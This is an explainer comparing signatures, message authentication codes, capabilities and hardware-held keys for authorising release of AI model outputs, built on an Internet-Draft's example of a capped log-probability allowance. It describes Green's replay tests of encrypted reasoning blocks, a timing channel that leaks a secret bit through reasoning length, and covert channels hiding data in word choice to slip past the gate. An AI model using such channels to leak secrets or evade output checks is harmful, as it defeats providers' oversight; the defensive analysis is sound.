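# Authorising the release of model outputs: signatures, message authentication codes, protected handles and hardware-held keys compared

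## What a release authorisation is, and the four ways to make one

Companies that offer large AI models run them on a model-serving system, the machines and software that accept a request, run the model and return the result. Workers, usually programs that drive graphics processors (GPUs), compute the output. A validator decides whether the output may leave, and a release gate, the last component on the way out, lets it through or withholds it. The recipient may be a person, a customer's program or, when the model has written a tool call such as an instruction to send an e-mail, the program that carries out the instruction. Release is the step at which an output becomes usable outside the serving system, whether the output is text sent to a recipient or a tool call handed over for execution.

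A release authorisation is a checkable statement that the validator permits one particular release, or a narrowly bounded set of releases. It is needed because workers can finish an output before the validator has ruled on it, and nobody outside may have the output in the meantime. If the validator approves, the gate must be able to check that the approval is genuine and applies only to that output. A bare message reading "approved" is not enough, because it could come from any compromised program on the internal network. Minting an authorisation means creating one that the gate will accept.

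Engineers have four main ways to make the statement checkable: public-key signatures, message authentication codes, handles or capabilities, and keys held in hardware. In *Beyond Attestation*, Das (2026) asks whether every release requires a public-key signature, and answers no. The work is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It dates from 6 September 2026, lapses on 10 March 2027 and has no IETF endorsement. Das, its only author and an independent inventor, lists seven international patent applications related to the design and has filed a patent disclosure about the draft with the IETF (2026). The draft's question and example are useful, but its answers need support from other sources.

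Forgery is a problem because the validator and the gate are usually separate, so a message has to carry the decision from one to the other. The validator needs the policy, the customer's record and a running count, while the gate has to sit where the data leave, which according to Das could be an application gateway, the processor's firmware or the equipment at the edge of the network. If both were in a single program, the decision would be a value in memory and there would be no message to forge.

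### The evaluation partner and the auditor

In Das's example, a provider runs a proprietary model on a cluster of confidential GPUs. These are a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor area whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. A partner company is evaluating the model and has an account to query it. For one limited task, the partner may also receive at most 100 responses containing detailed log probabilities.

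A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. An ordinary answer contains only the chosen tokens, while a log-probability response also gives the logarithms of the probabilities, including those of tokens the model didn't choose. The provider limits access to this extra information because it is useful for distillation, the practice of training one model to imitate another. Das concedes that most known distillation of leading models has used only ordinary text, which the limit doesn't cover. He also concedes that each provider decides which output to restrict, and that another provider might give log probabilities to everyone. Neither concession affects the example, which requires only that there be a rule somebody must enforce.

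Suppose the partner has received 99 such responses and asks for another. A worker computes it. The validator finds one release left in the allowance, raises the count to 100 and creates an authorisation. The gate checks the authorisation and sends the response. If the partner asks again, the worker may well compute response 101 correctly, but the validator creates no authorisation, so the gate does not send it.

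The comparison also needs an auditor, who is not in Das's scenario. Months later, the auditor asks which log-probability responses went out and whether there were ever more than 100. The auditor works for neither company and has no reason to take the provider's word.

In the simplest arrangement, the provider controls the workers, the validator and the gate. The partner controls the program that sends its requests and receives the responses, and the auditor controls their own machine. If the provider rents its GPUs, a cloud operator controls the host computers, and the provider may not want that operator's administrators to be able to approve releases either.

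Which components may share a key depends on their trust domain, not just on who owns them. A trust domain is a set of components that one party controls and that can safely share the same secrets. The provider owns the workers, but they run a lot of frequently changing code on input written by strangers. A worker that could create authorisations could approve its own output, which would make the gate's check worthless. A careful provider therefore puts the validator and the gate in one trust domain and keeps the workers outside it. The partner and the auditor each have their own trust domain.

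### What a login, an attested machine and a watermark leave open

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Latacora's *A Child's Garden of Inter-Service Authentication Schemes* (2018), a security consultancy's guide to how programs prove their identity to one another, separates "who are you" from "what are you allowed to do" and treats the second as the harder problem. The partner's credentials are as valid on request 101 as on request 1. They may not even show that the partner sent the request, because most API keys (the strings that customers' programs send with each request) are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

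Permissions and quotas come closer to a release authorisation. A counter where requests enter the provider's system could refuse the 101st request before it reached a worker. Das objects that such a quota does not by itself rule out a bypass: privileged software inside the system might avoid the counter, somebody might restore an old copy of it, two simultaneous requests might both take the last remaining slot, or the same data might leave by another exit. These weaknesses are real, but they concern where the check runs and how reliable its records are. Das in effect grants this, writing that a check without such protections is an ordinary policy gate of the kind existing mechanisms already provide. A release authorisation is therefore familiar access control, applied at the exit and tied to a particular output.

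Attestation is signed evidence of which hardware and software hold a key or run a computation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for it and, unlike Das's draft, represents IETF consensus. A device (the attester) produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against reference values and issues a result. The architecture leaves decisions "such as authorization decisions" to a relying party, which applies its own policy to that result.

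In some cases, passing attestation is almost enough to authorise a release. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose server hands over a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt one, once a device has passed attestation. This works because the manufacturer needs to know whether the device is fit to hold the model. The decision on the partner's last request depends on how much of its allowance the partner has already used. The same GPU, with the same firmware and measured software, computed responses 100 and 101, so its attestation would look equally good for both. Das adds that systems appraise platforms when a session or workload starts, not at each output. Appraising them more often would not help much if the evidence still described only the platform and not the partner's remaining allowance.

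Watermarks and provenance marks show where an output came from. A watermark is a pattern in the output that a detector can later recognise. Response 101 would carry the same watermark as response 100. A provenance mark is a record, often signed, that is attached to the output or stored beside it. Das discusses one proposed format, the Attested Inference Receipt, in which a signed record ties a model's identity and fingerprints of the input and output to one completed run of the model. A sequence number lets a verifier notice a missing receipt, but only afterwards, because a missing receipt does not hold back the response. Even a flawless receipt does not establish that the response should have been released. The auditor will want such records, but the gate cannot rely on them because it needs a decision before the output leaves.

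The distinction also applies to tool calls, where a wrong release may do immediate damage. A mark identifying which model wrote a payment instruction would not recover the money once it had been sent. In a companion draft, *Enterprise Output Finality* (2026), Das requires that a generated output not become mail, a file, a payment or a tool invocation merely because the model has finished.

### How each mechanism works

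An authorisation has to identify the output it covers, and a log-probability response can be long, so the usual solution is to use a cryptographic hash function. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, the US standards institute's handbook for federal agencies, explains that such a function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, from which nobody can practically recover the input. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The validator hashes the response it approved, and the gate hashes the response it receives and compares the two values. If they match, the gate can treat the response as the one the validator approved.

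However, a hash does not show that anyone approved the output, because anyone can compute one, including an attacker who has just swapped the response. Shirey (2007) explains in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that someone who alters data in transit can alter its checksum to match, so the checksum needs cryptographic protection of its own. The same caution applies to the "cryptographic commitments" in Das's list of possible mechanisms, since a commitment fixes which output the parties mean but somebody still has to approve that output.

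A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key K, which the validator and the gate share. For an authorisation m, which contains the hash of the output, the validator computes a short tag t = MAC(K, m) and sends m and t together. The gate also computes MAC(K, m) and accepts if the result equals t. Even an attacker who can obtain valid tags for messages of their own choosing must be unable, in practice, to produce a valid tag for any other message. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* lists three approved general-purpose algorithms, HMAC, KMAC and CMAC. They protect only against people who lack the key, because the same operation both makes and checks a tag. The gate could therefore make authorisations too, which is harmless while it and the validator belong to one trust domain. If the auditor were also given K, the auditor could make authorisations as well, and a valid tag would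 no longer show which key holder had made it.

A digital signature uses two keys. The validator computes s = Sign(sk, m) with a private key sk, and anyone holding the matching public key pk can run Verify(pk, m, s), which returns yes or no. In an example in LinuxSecurity's *Security Dictionary*, Alice signs with her private key and Bob verifies with the public key she has given him. The advantage, as Latacora describes it, is that Bob can verify Alice's token but "can't necessarily mint" a new one. He could mint one if somebody copied the private key to his machine for convenience. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be protected from substitution, because an attacker who replaces the gate's copy with their own public key can sign anything and have the gate accept it.

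A handle can authorise a release without a calculation over the message. The validator writes a row in a protected table, recording the output's hash and recipient and marking the row as unused, then gives the worker the row's number. The worker presents the number to the gate, which looks it up. This number is a handle, a reference that has meaning only inside the system that issued it. A simple number such as 17 offers little protection because anyone can type it. A handle becomes a capability when it names an object, carries the right to use it and cannot be forged. The system can prevent forgery by keeping a separate table for each holder, so that 17 works only for the worker that received it, or by making the reference a random number too long to guess. Latacora gives 16 random bytes, or 128 bits, as the usual minimum for bearer tokens.

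Under Shirey's definition, the system accepts possession of a capability token as proof of the holder's right. But Das wants release authorisations to be of no general use to whoever holds them. Both requirements can be met if the row permits only the release that the validator has already approved, to the recipient it has already named. A thief who presents a copied reference can then trigger only that release.

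A hardware-held key is kept in a chip or a protected area of a processor. Software can use the key there, but the designers intend it never to leave. The key is device-local if it exists on only one device. A familiar example of such hardware is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent module that, according to NIST, can establish a device's identity, store keys securely and help report the state of the system. Protecting the key matters because, as Das accepts, an attacker who extracts it can forge an authorisation for any release within its scope, however carefully the designer chose the fields. Hardware makes the key hard to copy, but a program with permission to call the chip can still use it to authorise the wrong thing.

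| Mechanism | Who can mint | Who can check | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Every holder of the shared key | Every holder of the same key | The shared key, in every place that holds it |
| Digital signature | Holders of the private key | Anyone with the authentic public key | The private key |
| Handle or capability looked up in a table | Any component that can write to the table | The system that keeps the table | Nothing, for an index that works only for its holder; the reference itself, if its safety lies in being unguessable |
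| Hardware-held key | Any program that can make the device use the key for minting | For a MAC, holders of the same key; for a signature, anyone with the public key | The key inside the device |

The last row depends on the first two because a device uses a hardware-held key to compute a MAC or a signature. Real systems combine "MAC-based mechanisms", "capability references" and "device-local keys", which address different design questions, although Das's draft lists them as though a designer would pick one.

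Capabilities can combine methods in the same way. A capability that has to be used outside the table can carry its own contents, with a MAC or a signature to protect them from tampering. Macaroons, a token design that Latacora recommends, do this with an HMAC tag at the end of each token. To pass on a narrower permission, a holder adds a restriction and computes a new tag using the old one as the key, so a chain of MACs protects the resulting capability.

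In the partner's case, the provider might give the validator and the gate a shared MAC key, with each copy held in a chip, and have the validator sign a list of releases for the auditor with a separate private key. The auditor could then confirm that the list came from the validator without being able to approve releases. The signature would not prove that the list was complete.

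## What the authorisation must say, and how it is used only once

A provider has to decide what an authorisation will contain before choosing a mechanism to protect it, because all four mechanisms protect only the content that the validator supplies. If that content doesn't identify the recipient, none of them can stop a compromised worker from sending the partner's response to somebody else.

For release 100 in the partner's evaluation, the authorisation could contain these eight fields, shown with invented values:

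| Field | Value for release 100 | Substitution it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Output digest | SHA-256 hash of the response | Sending a different response under the same approval |
| Model | Model A, build 17 | Using an approval for one model to release another model's output |
| Output class | Log probabilities | Using an approval for one kind of output to send a more sensitive kind |
| Destination | The partner's account and the public key of its connection | Sending the response to another customer |
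| Quantity | 1 response of at most 500 tokens | Stretching one approval over several responses, or over a much longer one |
| Epoch | 7 | Using an approval that predates a change of policy or a revocation |
| Reservation number | 100 | Using the approval twice |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after issue | Keeping an unused approval and presenting it later |

Das lists most of these fields, along with the workload's identity, the requester, the policy and a nonce. His reference code also authenticates a scope, which names the allowance that a release counts against. If the partner had a second allowance, for 10,000 diagnostic records, the scope would stop a worker from counting log-probability responses against it. Expiry isn't among the authenticated fields he names, though he allows a time limit when one authorisation covers a batch.

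The output digest fixes the exact bytes, but the authorisation also states the model, class and quantity. The validator needs these three fields when it approves a stream whose later parts don't exist yet and so can't be hashed. They also let the gate apply its own rules, such as never sending log probabilities through a particular exit.

A limit on quantity needs a carefully chosen unit. Das's limit is 100 responses, but a partner who wanted training data could get more of it by asking for long answers. If each response gives 20 alternatives per token, 100 responses of 50 tokens contain 100,000 log probabilities, while 100 responses of 5,000 tokens contain 10 million.

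For Das, the destination is whoever controls the receiving end, which a network address may not identify. A customer's account, a public key or the identity of an encrypted connection could identify them. The gate has to read the destination from the connection it is about to use and compute the digest from the bytes it is about to send. If it relied on values from the worker, a compromised worker could supply the approved destination and digest for a different release.

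A provider might also include a hash of the request, as *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) does. In a release authorisation, this hash would stop a worker from returning an approved response as the answer to a different question from the same partner.

### Encoding the fields

A MAC or a signature protects a string of bytes, so the validator has to turn the fields into bytes in a way that the gate can't misread. Suppose it joins the account number to the quantity. Account 12 with quantity 1 becomes 121, and so does account 1 with quantity 21. The two have the same tag, so a worker could present an approval of one response for account 12 as an approval of 21 responses for account 1. An encoding that fixes the order of the fields and states each field's length removes the ambiguity. The encoding should also begin with a label that states the message's purpose. Otherwise,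 if the validator uses the same key to protect its log, a worker might be able to pass off a log entry as an authorisation.

Authorisation can also fail when two programs read the same bytes differently. In 2018, the authentication company Duo Security described this failure in several libraries for SAML, a format used by one website to confirm a user's identity to another. An attacker could register a name such as alice@example.com.attacker.net, obtain a signed statement for it and insert a comment straight after "alice@example.com". The signature check ignored comments, so the signature remained valid. But the code that extracted the name stopped at the comment, so the website logged the attacker in as alice@example.com.

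Das's code writes the fields in JSON, a common text format for data, using rules that always produce the same bytes from the same fields. But if a message contains two values for "quantity", some JSON parsers keep the first and others keep the last. The gate is safer if it checks the tag over the exact bytes it received, parses them once, rejects duplicate or unknown fields, and bases every later decision on the parsed result.

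Alternatively, the gate can build its own version of the authorisation from the release it has received and check the tag against that. If the encoding is unambiguous, any mismatch between the two programs makes the gate refuse a genuine release, which causes an outage but does not leak anything.

### Genuine blocks in the wrong conversation

A deployed system illustrates what happens when protected content is authentic but isn't tied to where it belongs. Reasoning models write hidden working notes before they answer. Some providers send the customer's program an encrypted copy of these notes, and the program returns it with the next request so that the server doesn't have to store the conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the encrypted copy in a field called "signature". The server checks this copy on its way in, whereas a release gate checks outputs on their way out,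 but both face the same problem of binding content to its proper place.

The cryptographer Matthew Green tested these blocks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026). The server returned an error when he altered any of the encrypted data, but it accepted an old block sent back intact, even in another session or under a different account. OpenAI's system also accepted blocks from a different model, while Anthropic's tended to reject them.

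Acceptance alone doesn't show that the model read the old notes, and in most trials they had no visible effect. But in one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Green took the block from a session that had reasoned about a social security number and replayed it under another account. The new session produced the same number without being asked for it. He could not extract secrets reliably. When he had told the model to keep something from the user, it usually still did after the replay.

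Green inferred that each provider was "probably using a single global key" for every customer's blocks. If so, anyone who obtained that key could read all the blocks that customers had saved. His tests don't prove that there was only one key, because a server with many keys could choose the right one from an identifier inside the block. A single key also wouldn't be enough to explain the replays, because the server could still refuse a block from another account if the authenticated content named the account and the server checked it.

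The blocks needed a specified destination. Single use would be the wrong remedy here, because a legitimate program may have to send the same block back on several turns. *Thinking encryption*, Amazon's documentation for Claude on AWS, describes the field as a way to verify that Claude generated the block. That check establishes only the block's origin, so a replayed block would still pass.

OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce his report. He sent his scripts, but too late. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in the replays, though it might change its advice to developers.

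Anthropic's system has since changed. According to its support pages, the server now drops reasoning from accounts not linked to the one making the request, and continues without an error. Accounts in the same parent organisation count as linked. Anthropic says the change is meant to keep a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it, and to stop people who collect transcripts for distillation from moving them to a new account after a ban.

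Anthropic's developer documentation also describes blocks bound to one conversation and one model. Developers can use a control whose name includes the date 1 August 2026 to choose whether a mismatch drops the block or causes an error. Setting the control "opts the request into enforcement", which suggests that enforcement is not yet automatic for every account. These changes apply only to Anthropic, and Green's results for OpenAI describe its system as it was in May.

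Checks on blocks can also reject legitimate traffic. In January 2026, before Green's tests, Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reported that blocks from one platform offering Claude could be rejected as invalid when a customer sent them to another. During the incident, Anthropic advised against mixing traffic between platforms.

### From candidate release to consumed authorisation

Correct fields establish which release the validator approved. To make the approval work only once, the system also needs a record that changes. In Das's design, release 100 goes through these steps:

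1. The worker computes the response and submits it as a candidate release, which nobody outside can use yet.
2. The validator checks the policy, the recipient, the epoch and the remaining allowance.
3. The validator reserves one place in the allowance, which moves the protected count from 99 to 100.
4. The validator issues an authorisation tied to that reservation and to this response.
5. The gate checks that the authorisation is genuine, compares its fields with the actual release, and looks up the current epoch and the status of the reservation.
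6. The gate marks the reservation as consumed and releases the response.

The gate repeats some of the validator's work because, after approval, the provider may revoke the partner's access or a worker may swap the response.

An implementation that follows Das's pseudocode for this sequence literally could approve one response and send another with the same attributes. The pseudocode computes the digest from the release's attributes, such as the model, class and destination, has the gate verify those attributes, and then releases the response, but Das's list of attributes doesn't include a hash of the response. His reference code closes this gap by hashing the response together with the attributes, and one of its tests changes the response after approval to confirm that the gate refuses it.

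### Release 101, replay and simultaneous requests

With the count at 100, the validator can't reserve a place for response 101, so the gate withholds it, but the delay before the refusal can still reveal information. In a separate experiment, Green put a secret in a model's instructions and told the model to do a long calculation if a chosen bit was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same either way, but the amount of hidden reasoning and the response time differed. A partner who has used up the allowance could time each refusal in a similar way. The validator can prevent this by checking the allowance before the worker starts as well as at release, which also saves the computation.

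In a replay, somebody presents the authorisation for release 100 again. Its tag or signature is still valid and its digest still matches the response, but the gate rejects it because the record shows reservation 100 as consumed. A nonce alone would not prevent this, because the gate can detect a repeated value only if it has stored the earlier one.

The expiry time limits how long the gate must store each authorisation's number. Once an authorisation has expired, the gate can delete its number and refuse the authorisation on the expiry time alone, provided nobody can turn back the gate's clock. If the provider runs several gates, they must share the record of used numbers, or each authorisation must name the one gate that may accept it. Otherwise a worker could present the same authorisation once at every gate.

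Simultaneous requests cause a different error. Suppose the count is 99 and two requests arrive together. If the validator reads the count, checks that it is below 100 and then writes the new value, it may read 99 for both requests before updating the count for either. Both requests then pass the check, and the validator writes 100 each time. The partner receives 101 responses, but the record shows 100.

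The validator therefore has to do the check and the increase in one atomic operation, which no other request can interrupt. Das's code does this with a database transaction that blocks other writers, and in his test several requests compete for the last place and only one gets it. A provider with two separate clusters could give each its own share of the allowance, say 60 and 40, which the other can't use, so that they don't have to consult each other on every release.

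### Restored snapshots and crashes

Cloud operators can save a snapshot of a virtual machine and restore it later. Suppose an attacker restores the validator's machine to a time when the count stood at 20. If the only copy of the count is inside that machine, the partner gains 80 extra releases. If the machine also held the only record of consumed reservations, old authorisations that haven't expired may work again. Cryptographic checks won't detect the rollback, because everything in the snapshot was genuine when it was saved.

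In Das's version of the case, the restored application shows 20 releases while a separate protected record still shows 100, and the validator relies on the protected record. That record must be kept where restoring a snapshot cannot change it, such as in a hardware counter that only increases or a service that the attacker cannot restore to an earlier state. The current epoch needs the same protection, or the snapshot would bring back the old epoch along with the old count. Copying a running machine is as dangerous as restoring an old one, since each copy could use the last remaining release.

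Recovery after a crash depends on how far the release had got. If the validator reserved place 100 but the gate never consumed the reservation, the response didn't leave through the gate. The validator can return the place to the allowance, as long as it first cancels the reservation so that a delayed authorisation can't use it.

If the gate crashes around the time it sends a response, it may be impossible to tell whether the partner received it. Returning the place could then give the partner 101 responses, while keeping it consumed could leave the partner with only 99. Das's code marks the authorisation as consumed before it hands over the response, so a release happens at most once and sometimes not at all. His pseudocode releases the response before finalising the reservation, so the outcome is uncertain if the system stops between the two steps. He says that a production system must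 define how it recovers.

The gate can often avoid the choice by storing the response and resending the same bytes to the same recipient under the same reservation number. A second copy of the same log probabilities gives the partner no new information. Resending a tool call is riskier, because a second copy of a payment instruction could move the money twice unless the program that makes the payment recognises the reservation number and ignores the repeat.

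### An epoch change in mid-stream

An epoch lets the provider cancel many unused authorisations at once. If the provider discovers that the partner's account is compromised, it can advance the epoch from 7 to 8, and the gate will refuse anything issued under epoch 7. Das suggests doing the same after a change of policy, model or firmware. If all customers share one epoch, revoking one customer's access also cancels everyone else's unused authorisations, and the validator has to issue them again. Separate epochs for each customer avoid this but give the gate more values to track.

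An early version of Das's code missed the case where the epoch changes between approval and release. An authorisation issued under epoch 7 could still look valid after the protected record had moved to epoch 8. A review found the problem, and the gate now rereads the current epoch at release.

Streaming makes the interval longer. Providers often send an answer in chunks while the model is still generating it, so the epoch may change partway through. The gate can't recall chunks it has already sent, but it can withhold the rest if it checks the epoch again during the stream. If it checks only at the start, it will keep sending under a revoked authorisation until the response ends.

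Das lets each deployment set the maximum delay. Suppose a gate sends 20 chunks a second and checks the epoch every 50 chunks. After the epoch changes, the partner could keep receiving data for up to 2.5 seconds plus the time the change takes to reach the gate. If the gate cannot find out the current epoch, it has to stop the stream. Otherwise, an attacker could keep the stream open by blocking the update.

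The validator can approve each chunk separately, with its own digest, or approve the whole stream in advance within limits on length, class, recipient and epoch. Separate approvals should include a stream identifier and the chunk's position, so that a worker can't reorder chunks or move one into another response. With approval in advance, the gate can't check the content of later chunks, so it enforces only the limits. In either case, the provider has to decide whether an interrupted response counts against the partner's allowance. Counting tokens would be fairer than counting responses, and harder to exploit, because the partner has already received some of the log probabilities.

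### What the reference code establishes

Das's reference implementation is a small Python program. It hashes the release with SHA-256, protects the authorisation with HMAC-SHA-256 and keeps the count in SQLite, a database that runs inside the program. All 14 of its tests pass, including those for an exhausted allowance, replay, a changed destination, a changed response, simultaneous requests and a new epoch after approval.

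OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped write both the program and its tests, so the same mistaken assumption could appear in both. Das reports no independent security audit or formal verification. He ran the program on an ordinary virtual machine, without a GPU or a TEE, and gives no measurements from a production system. The HMAC key is a fixed development key that he warns against using in practice.

The program also fails one of the cases in Das's own scenario. Its SQLite file survives a restart, but he acknowledges that it offers no protection against someone who restores an old disk image or a snapshot of the whole machine. The program's description of its own security therefore reports that it has no rollback protection. It also reports no control over other exits, because the gate checks only the releases that pass through it. A worker that can open its own network connection can send data out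 without passing through the gate.

The tests are evidence that the state changes work as intended on one machine. They don't cover thousands of GPUs in several regions sharing one allowance, which Das leaves to future work. The design is still changing. Version 02 of the draft is dated 31 August 2026, and version 03 followed six days later.

### False labels

Every check described so far relies on the output class being correct. Suppose a compromised worker returns log probabilities but labels them as ordinary text. If the provider releases ordinary text without counting it, as Das's design permits, the response never reaches the allowance check. If the provider requires an authorisation for ordinary text too, the validator may approve the response because of its label. The gate then releases the log probabilities uncounted, because the digest matches, the recipient is correct and the tag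 is valid. A stronger signature would not prevent this, because it protects the label from alteration but does not check whether it is true.

Das calls this "a real gap if left unaddressed". He proposes running the component that sets the class, or a second check on it, inside the same protected domain as the gate. For instance, the gate could inspect the structure of each response and refuse anything on the ordinary route that contains more than a text field. This would stop a worker that simply attached the usual list of log probabilities.

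A more determined attacker could write the probabilities into the text or hide them in the choice of words. The provider can't withhold the probabilities from the workers, who need them to choose each token. Limits on the length and number of ordinary responses reduce how much can leak, but Das doesn't claim to eliminate these covert channels.

Tool calls are easier to classify because the gate can check which operation the receiving program will carry out. If a worker labels a payment as a harmless lookup, the gate can ignore the label and classify the call by the tool name and arguments it is about to pass on.

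## Message authentication codes inside one trust domain

Suppose the validator has encoded the fields of release 100 as a string of bytes, m, and has to protect m on its way to the gate. The provider keeps both components in one trust domain, so they can share a secret key K and use a MAC. Das's code uses HMAC, a method that Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specified for building a MAC from an existing hash function:

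HMAC(K, m) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is the hash function, here SHA-256. The sign ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ (XOR, or exclusive or) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. K₀ is the key padded to the length of one SHA-256 block, 64 bytes. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, each repeated 64 times.

With a 32-byte key, the validator mints the authorisation as follows:

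1. It adds 32 zero bytes to K, which gives K₀.
2. It XORs K₀ with ipad, appends m and hashes the whole string. The result is a 32-byte inner hash.
3. It XORs K₀ with opad, appends the inner hash and hashes again. The result is the 32-byte tag t.
4. It sends m and t to the gate.

To check the authorisation, the gate repeats the first three steps on the exact bytes of m that it received and compares its result with t. If they differ, it refuses the release. If they match, it compares the fields with the actual release and consumes the reservation. A worker that carries the message can read it, because HMAC doesn't encrypt m, but can't change it without invalidating the tag.

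The key should be random and always the same length. HMAC pads short keys with zeros, so adding a zero byte to the end of a short key leaves its tags unchanged. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), a draft meant to replace NIST's 2008 standard, requires a key of at least 128 bits. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend a key at least as long as the hash output, which is 256 bits for SHA-256.

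### Errors in building and comparing tags

HMAC uses two hashes because hashing the key followed by the message just once, t = H(K ‖ m), is unsafe with SHA-256. SHA-256 reads its input one block at a time and updates a 32-byte internal state after each block. Its output is the state after the last block, so anyone who sees t can load it as the starting state and continue hashing. They obtain a valid tag for m followed by some padding and any text they like. They need to know or guess the length of K, but not K itself.

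This is called a length-extension attack. A compromised worker could use it to append a second quantity field to the authorisation for release 100. If the gate's parser kept the last of two duplicate fields, the gate would accept a quantity of 50 instead of 1. HMAC prevents this because the attacker never sees the inner hash. Extending the outer hash doesn't help either, because the gate always computes it over one block of key material and exactly 32 further bytes.

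Putting the key last, t = H(m ‖ K), stops length extension, but if an attacker finds two messages that bring the hash function to the same internal state, both will have the same tag under every key. The attacker can search for such a pair without contacting the validator. The comparable attack on HMAC requires tags made with the secret key. For a hash function with 128-bit output, Krawczyk and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need tags for about 2⁶⁴ messages, which would take 250,000 years to send over a 1 Gbit/s link. Nobody has found two such messages for SHA-256, but HMAC depends less on that remaining true.

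Comparing tags can also leak information. If the gate compares the two tags byte by byte and stops at the first difference, it takes slightly longer to reject a tag whose first byte is correct. An attacker who can measure the delay tries up to 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that took longest and moves on to the second. The attacker would need at most 8,192 guesses to find all 32 bytes, but would have to repeat each guess many times to average out random variation in the timing.

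A constant-time comparison removes the signal. The gate checks all 32 bytes, whatever they contain, and only then reports whether any differed. Programmers should use their cryptographic library's function for this, because an ordinary equality test often stops at the first difference. Short expiry times also make the attack harder, since the attacker has to present the same message repeatedly and the gate will soon refuse it as expired.

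### How long a tag must be

Some systems send only the first part of each tag to save space. An attacker can then try to guess the shortened tag. The attacker has to submit each guess to the gate, because nobody without the key can tell whether a tag is correct.

A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values. At a million guesses a second, an attacker guessing the tag for one unchanging message would need at most 72 minutes, and 36 on average. If authorisations expire after 30 seconds, the attacker has to keep changing the message, and values ruled out for one message may be correct for the next, so the average rises to 72 minutes. Under the same conditions, a 64-bit tag would take about 585,000 years on average.

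Sönmez Turan and Brandão allow tags as short as 32 bits but call for a careful risk analysis for tags under 64 bits. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend tags at least half as long as the hash output and never shorter than 80 bits, so at least 128 bits for SHA-256.

An attacker might guess a valid tag sooner than the average time to a forgery. With N guesses at a tag of λ bits, the chance of success is N/2^λ. Sönmez Turan and Brandão therefore require a system with shortened tags to set a maximum number of failed checks and retire the key at that limit. In their example, a system with 64-bit tags limits the probability of forgery to 2⁻⁴⁰, so it may allow 2²⁴ failed checks, or about 16.8 million.

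An attacker making a million guesses a second would use up that allowance in 17 seconds. They would almost certainly not have forged anything, but the provider would have to change the key, and they could then do the same with the new one. Sending the full 256-bit tag avoids this problem, because the same forgery probability would permit 2²¹⁶ failures. The gate should still record every bad tag, because a working validator never produces one, so even a single failure indicates a fault or an attack.

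### Keys for 3 validators and 40 gates

Even with a correct HMAC, anyone who can check a tag can also create one. This matters little with one validator and one gate, but a large provider might have 3 validators and 40 gates. If they all share one key, all 43 components can approve releases, although only the 3 validators should. An attacker who copies the key from any gate can create authorisations that the other 39 gates will accept.

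Separate keys reduce the exposure:

| Arrangement | Different keys | Keys held by each gate | Components that can mint for gate 17 | What keys stolen from gate 17 can approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key shared by all | 1 | 1 | 43 | Releases at all 40 gates |
| One key per gate, shared by the validators | 40 | 1 | The 3 validators and gate 17 | Releases at gate 17 |
| One key per validator and gate | 120 | 3 | The 3 validators and gate 17 | Releases at gate 17 |

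An attacker who fully controls gate 17 doesn't need its keys to release data there, because they can skip the check. If all the gates share one key, the attacker can use it to forge authorisations that the 39 healthy gates will accept. If each gate has separate keys, the stolen ones are useful only at gate 17, after the provider has repaired it but before it has replaced the keys. Separate keys also stop a worker from using one authorisation at several gates, since gate 18 will reject a tag made for gate 17.

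Both arrangements with separate keys limit the damage from a stolen gate equally well. The 120 keys help when a validator is compromised, because the provider can tell the gates to delete that validator's 40 keys and keep using the other 80, whereas with one key per gate it would have to replace all 40. If the provider finds a bad authorisation, it can also use the key to narrow the origin to one validator and one gate.

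The record of reservations also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. If the gate looks up each reservation, as in Das's design, the thief can't approve release 101 with the key alone, because no reservation exists for it. The thief could still take the unused reservation for release 100 and attach it to a different response. To prevent this, the validator can store the response's hash in the reservation record, so that the gate can check the response against it. This works only if the gates' keys don't permit changes to that record.

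### Deriving and rotating keys

Storing 120 independent secrets makes it easy to neglect them. Latacora warns that a secret tends never to be changed when it has to be generated for each pair of services and somebody might store it in code. The firm accepts pairwise secrets for a small, stable set of services.

A provider can avoid most of the storage by deriving the keys from a single random root key. HMAC can do this as well as authenticate messages, because its output looks random to anyone without the key. For validator 2, gate 17 and epoch 7, the derivation might have two steps:

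validator key = HMAC(root key, "validator", 2, epoch 7)

pair key = HMAC(validator key, "release authorisation", gate 17)

A separate key service holds the root. In each epoch it sends every validator one validator key, from which the validator can compute its 40 pair keys. It sends every gate only the 3 pair keys that the gate needs. A thief who steals gate 17's keys can't use them to compute the validator keys, the root, or the keys for gate 18 or for epoch 8. The key-derivation inputs need the same unambiguous encoding as the authorisation. Otherwise, in a system with more validators, validator 1 in epoch 17 might get the same key as validator 11 in epoch 7.

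Including the purpose, "release authorisation", in the key derivation gives approvals a different key from log entries, so a log entry cannot be accepted as an approval, or an approval as a log entry. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require that a key used for message authentication have no other use. The root and validator keys are therefore used only to derive other keys, and never to tag an authorisation directly.

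Deriving the keys from a root concentrates the risk in that root. Anyone who obtains it can compute all 120 keys for every past and future epoch, so the provider would have to generate a new root, not just move to a new epoch. The key service should therefore run little code and accept no input from customers.

Krawczyk and colleagues note that known attacks on HMAC don't dictate how often to change keys, but they recommend regular changes because these limit the damage from an exposed key. A planned change from epoch 7 to epoch 8 could work like this:

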